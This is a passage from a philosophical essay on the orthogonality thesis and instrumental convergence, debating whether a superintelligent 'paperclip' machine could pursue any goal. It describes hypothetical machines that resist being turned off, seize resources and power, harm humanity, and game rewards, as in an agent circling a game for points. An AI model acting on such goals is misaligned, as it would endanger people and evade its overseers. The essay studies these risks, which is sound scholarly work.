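Costa could reply that exterminating humanity is bad in itself, that according to Aquinas nobody chooses such a thing without some error, and that a superior intellect might be free of such errors. But the paperclip machine wants paperclips, which are harmless enough, rather than extermination for its own sake, and it ignores what it owes to the people in its way. This looks very much like the devil's sin. Costa would have to show that a superior intellect always considers the moral truths it knows, and Aquinas thinks that some of the angels failed to consider them.

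Costa's word "never" also conflicts with Aquinas's account of freedom. Aquinas holds that only a complete good compels the will, and Costa agrees that we want other goods freely. The survival of humanity is a very great good, but it isn't the machine's complete happiness. The machine could therefore focus on something our survival lacks, such as paperclips, and reject our survival for that reason.

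### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also complain about the word "intelligence", but they don't rely on souls. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people couldn't control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
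3. So superintelligent AI threatens the existence of humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The AI that escapes our control has *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The intelligence that can go with any goal is *instrumental*, the ability to find means to a goal without questioning the goal. People question their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that surpassed us in everything else couldn't do the same.

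Müller and Cannon then try to run the whole argument with instrumental intelligence. A chess program doesn't threaten anyone, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think of this would never think that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them, or that some goals are better than others. They admit that a merely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

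Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent machine could ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips. But it needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer of them, so it won't switch. Suppose, though, that a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip in sight unless it changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. It might then switch, because that would result in more paperclips.

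He treats the moral thoughts the same way. A machine that wants only to win at the board game Go can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins, the claim is false, and a very intelligent machine will reject it. If it means more suffering, the machine can accept the claim without caring about the suffering.

This explains why the machine might have such thoughts without acting on them. But it assumes that "better" can only mean "better for my present goal", much as Hobbes assumed that "good" means whatever a man wants. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was worthier, Häggström answered that if it could, its goal would never have been simply to make paperclips. On this reasoning, nobody could correct a final goal, because whatever standard they used to correct it would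 turn out to be their real goal. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, and that the Moral Realism Tall Order, if true, would defeat most of his reasoning.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) agrees with Müller and Cannon that it matters whether a goal merits pursuit, but assigns this question to wisdom, which it treats as separable from intelligence. On this view, designers would have to give a machine wisdom as well as intelligence. Müller and Cannon could answer that people, our best example of general intelligence, do ask whether their goals merit pursuit. This makes it likely that a superintelligent machine could ask the same question, but it might not act on the answer.

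### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung accepts that a superintelligent machine might reason about morality better than anyone and write the best ethics papers in the world. But the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, and someone who knows what she ought to do may not care. In a short summary of his paper, Dung compares the machine to a football player who wants his team to win. If the player stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so wanting his team to win gives him a reason to keep wanting it.

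People do change their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might be different. One is that our truly final goals are drives like those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is hard to believe, since hunger strikers put other things before food, and a man who comes to care about strangers doesn't do so as a way to get oxygen. Dung's other explanation is that we train many machines by reinforcement learning, which fixes their goals independently of how well they reason. Designers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become good at getting it. Some systems have learned to go round in circles in a video game because this collects points.

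Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true. He imagines a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it herself. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. They would likewise deny that a machine makes a genuine moral judgment if it says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

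The guise of the good has the same limitation if it is only a conceptual truth. Suppose a machine concludes that there is nothing good about paperclips but keeps producing them. A defender of the thesis can say that the machine is no longer acting intentionally, but it will produce just as many paperclips. The thesis could make us safer only if it describes how such machines work, so that a machine that lost its belief in the value of paperclips would stop producing them.

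Dung leaves open whether broad intelligence requires particular goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, and their needs shape what they learn. The paper therefore concludes that the paperclip machine is highly unrealistic. The link between intelligence and values is plausible for animals, but values that serve an animal's own needs can still harm others, as a wolf's do when it hunts sheep. We also can't assume that training by humans gives machines the same needs that evolution gave animals.

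Myers and Everett (2026) report in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that more capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, which seems to be some evidence that intelligence and morality go together. But they attribute this agreement largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without such training don't show it to the same degree. If so, the correlation is better evidence of what the developers wanted than of what intelligence does by itself.

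### Learning one's own goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that an intelligent machine would probably correct its goals even without discovering an independent moral truth. He begins with the goal "make as many paperclips as possible", which is imprecise. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips too small to clip anything, or paperclips in a world where nobody is left to use them. Designers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

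Learning a final goal seems impossible, however. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen explains that the machine would apparently need a further standard to correct such a goal, and then meeting that standard would be its final goal. Petersen thinks that coherence can serve as a standard without being a goal itself. His argument continues roughly like this:

1. To settle what its goal is, the machine must make its possible goals cohere with each other and with its beliefs.
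2. Its plans must also cohere over time, because it would otherwise end up plotting against its future self.
3. Software can split and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants.
4. The machine is itself a kind of descendant of its designers, so their goals bear on what its own goal is.
5. Their goals are connected in the same way with other people's.
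6. Making everyone's goals cohere is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

At the end of this process, the machine would be making paperclips that people could use.

The argument's weakest step is from the machine's descendants back to its designers. The machine wants its descendants to make paperclips because it wants there to be paperclips, which gives it no reason to adopt its designers' goals. People evolved sexual desire because it leads to reproduction, but those who know this can use contraception without being incoherent. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula could also learn what his ancestors wanted and not care.

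Petersen admits that his argument fails if designers can specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, because the machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a simpler reason to doubt that a machine would misunderstand its goal. Language models already understand morality and instructions fairly well, and are less likely than cruder systems to exploit a badly worded request. If we asked such a machine for paperclips, it would know that we didn't want the whole Earth turned into them. The paper allows that training may still give a machine goals somewhat different from those its designers intended. A machine could also understand what people want without wanting it, as Dung says about morality.

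The guise of the good offers another answer to Petersen's puzzle about final goals. On the content version, someone who wants a thing for its own sake believes that it is good, and she could be wrong. To correct her goal, she needs to learn more about what is good, but she doesn't need another goal. Petersen discusses a somewhat similar imaginary machine of Bostrom's, whose goal is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. As the machine learns about that person, it revises its beliefs about what those values are, but its goal stays the same.

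Aquinas thinks every will resembles this machine, since everyone wants the complete good but people differ about where to find it. Bostrom can agree that we could build such a machine and say that we could equally build one with a fixed goal of making paperclips. Aquinas's account would rule out the paperclip machine only if anything sufficiently intelligent had to have a will. He argues that anything with an intellect has a will, but by "intellect" he means more than the skill at planning that Bostrom calls intelligence.

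### Dangerous means

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, supposes that there are no limits on an intelligent agent's goals and asks whether this should frighten us. Bostrom thinks it should, because some means are useful for almost any end. For example, a machine will usually do better if it stays in existence, keeps its goals and acquires resources. Sharadin states the argument about resources like this:

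1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal that a superintelligent agent might have.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

Sharadin accepts the claim about instrumental reasons but questions the claim about resources. On one common view, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, and he asks what it must be more likely *than*. We can't always compare the action with doing nothing. In his example, Artie will get a job at Princeton by doing nothing, and will lose it by following up on the application. Doing nothing promotes Artie's goal, although it obviously doesn't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin prefers to compare particular actions:

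*Doing a rather than b promotes goal G if and only if pr(G | a) > pr(G | b).*

Here pr(*G* | *a*) is the probability that the agent achieves *G* if it does *a*. Suppose a machine has to fill one order for paperclips. Its chance of success is 99 percent if it uses its own factory, 90 percent if it first tries to seize a mine, and zero if it does nothing. Seizing the mine promotes its goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with using its factory. So we can't say that acquiring resources promotes a goal until we know what else the agent could do. Sharadin also denies that Bostrom's conclusion can rest on a different account of promotion, on which an action has to fit the goal. He thinks arguments of this kind shouldn't worry us unless someone gives a better account of promotion.

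He is right that an intuition about the usefulness of resources isn't enough. But the factory is the better choice in this example because the machine has to fill only one order. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it can always use another mine, and seizing one may well be its best option. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion from this kind of argument. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident, before we use a machine, that it won't seek it.

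### Would wanting paperclips make sense?

Anscombe's demand for intelligibility might seem to rule out paperclips as a final goal. A person who wants paperclips can explain that they hold papers together, but a machine with that goal would want them even if no papers were left, and couldn't say what would be good about having them. In this it resembles Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason. If Anscombe is right that wanting something requires having in mind a real form of good, the machine apparently doesn't want paperclips in the full sense.

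But her examples don't establish this, since an action can baffle us and still be intentional. The machine may baffle us because we don't know what it finds attractive, or because it acts without finding anything attractive. Neither possibility shows that it can't have the goal.

Armstrong points out how strange human motives can be, citing foot-fetishists, serial killers, people who eat parts of themselves, and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. He argues that if we can build AI at all, we could build one with any goal that a human has had. But a defender of Anscombe's demand can say that these people saw something recognisable in what they did, such as pleasure or excitement. To test her claim, we would need someone who wanted a thing without seeing anything of this kind in it.

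If Yao is right that we can desire only what human beings naturally find attractive, that would explain why paperclips baffle us as a final goal. But a machine with a different constitution might be drawn to different things, so this would limit only our desires. Anscombe's stricter view would apply to every agent, and someone who held it could deny that the machine really wants anything. Petersen answers that a machine that behaves as if it valued paperclips above all else is equally dangerous whether or not its values are genuine. The demand for intelligibility may therefore affect how we describe such a machine, but it doesn't make the machine impossible.

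Still, the good that the machine sees in paperclips, if it sees any, affects how many it has reason to make. If it valued them for holding papers together, it would have no reason to make more than people could use. Petersen says that a machine whose paperclips had to be useful would be considerably less threatening. But other intelligible goods don't set such a limit. If the machine found paperclips beautiful, we could understand why it wanted them, and it might still want to turn the whole planet into paperclips.
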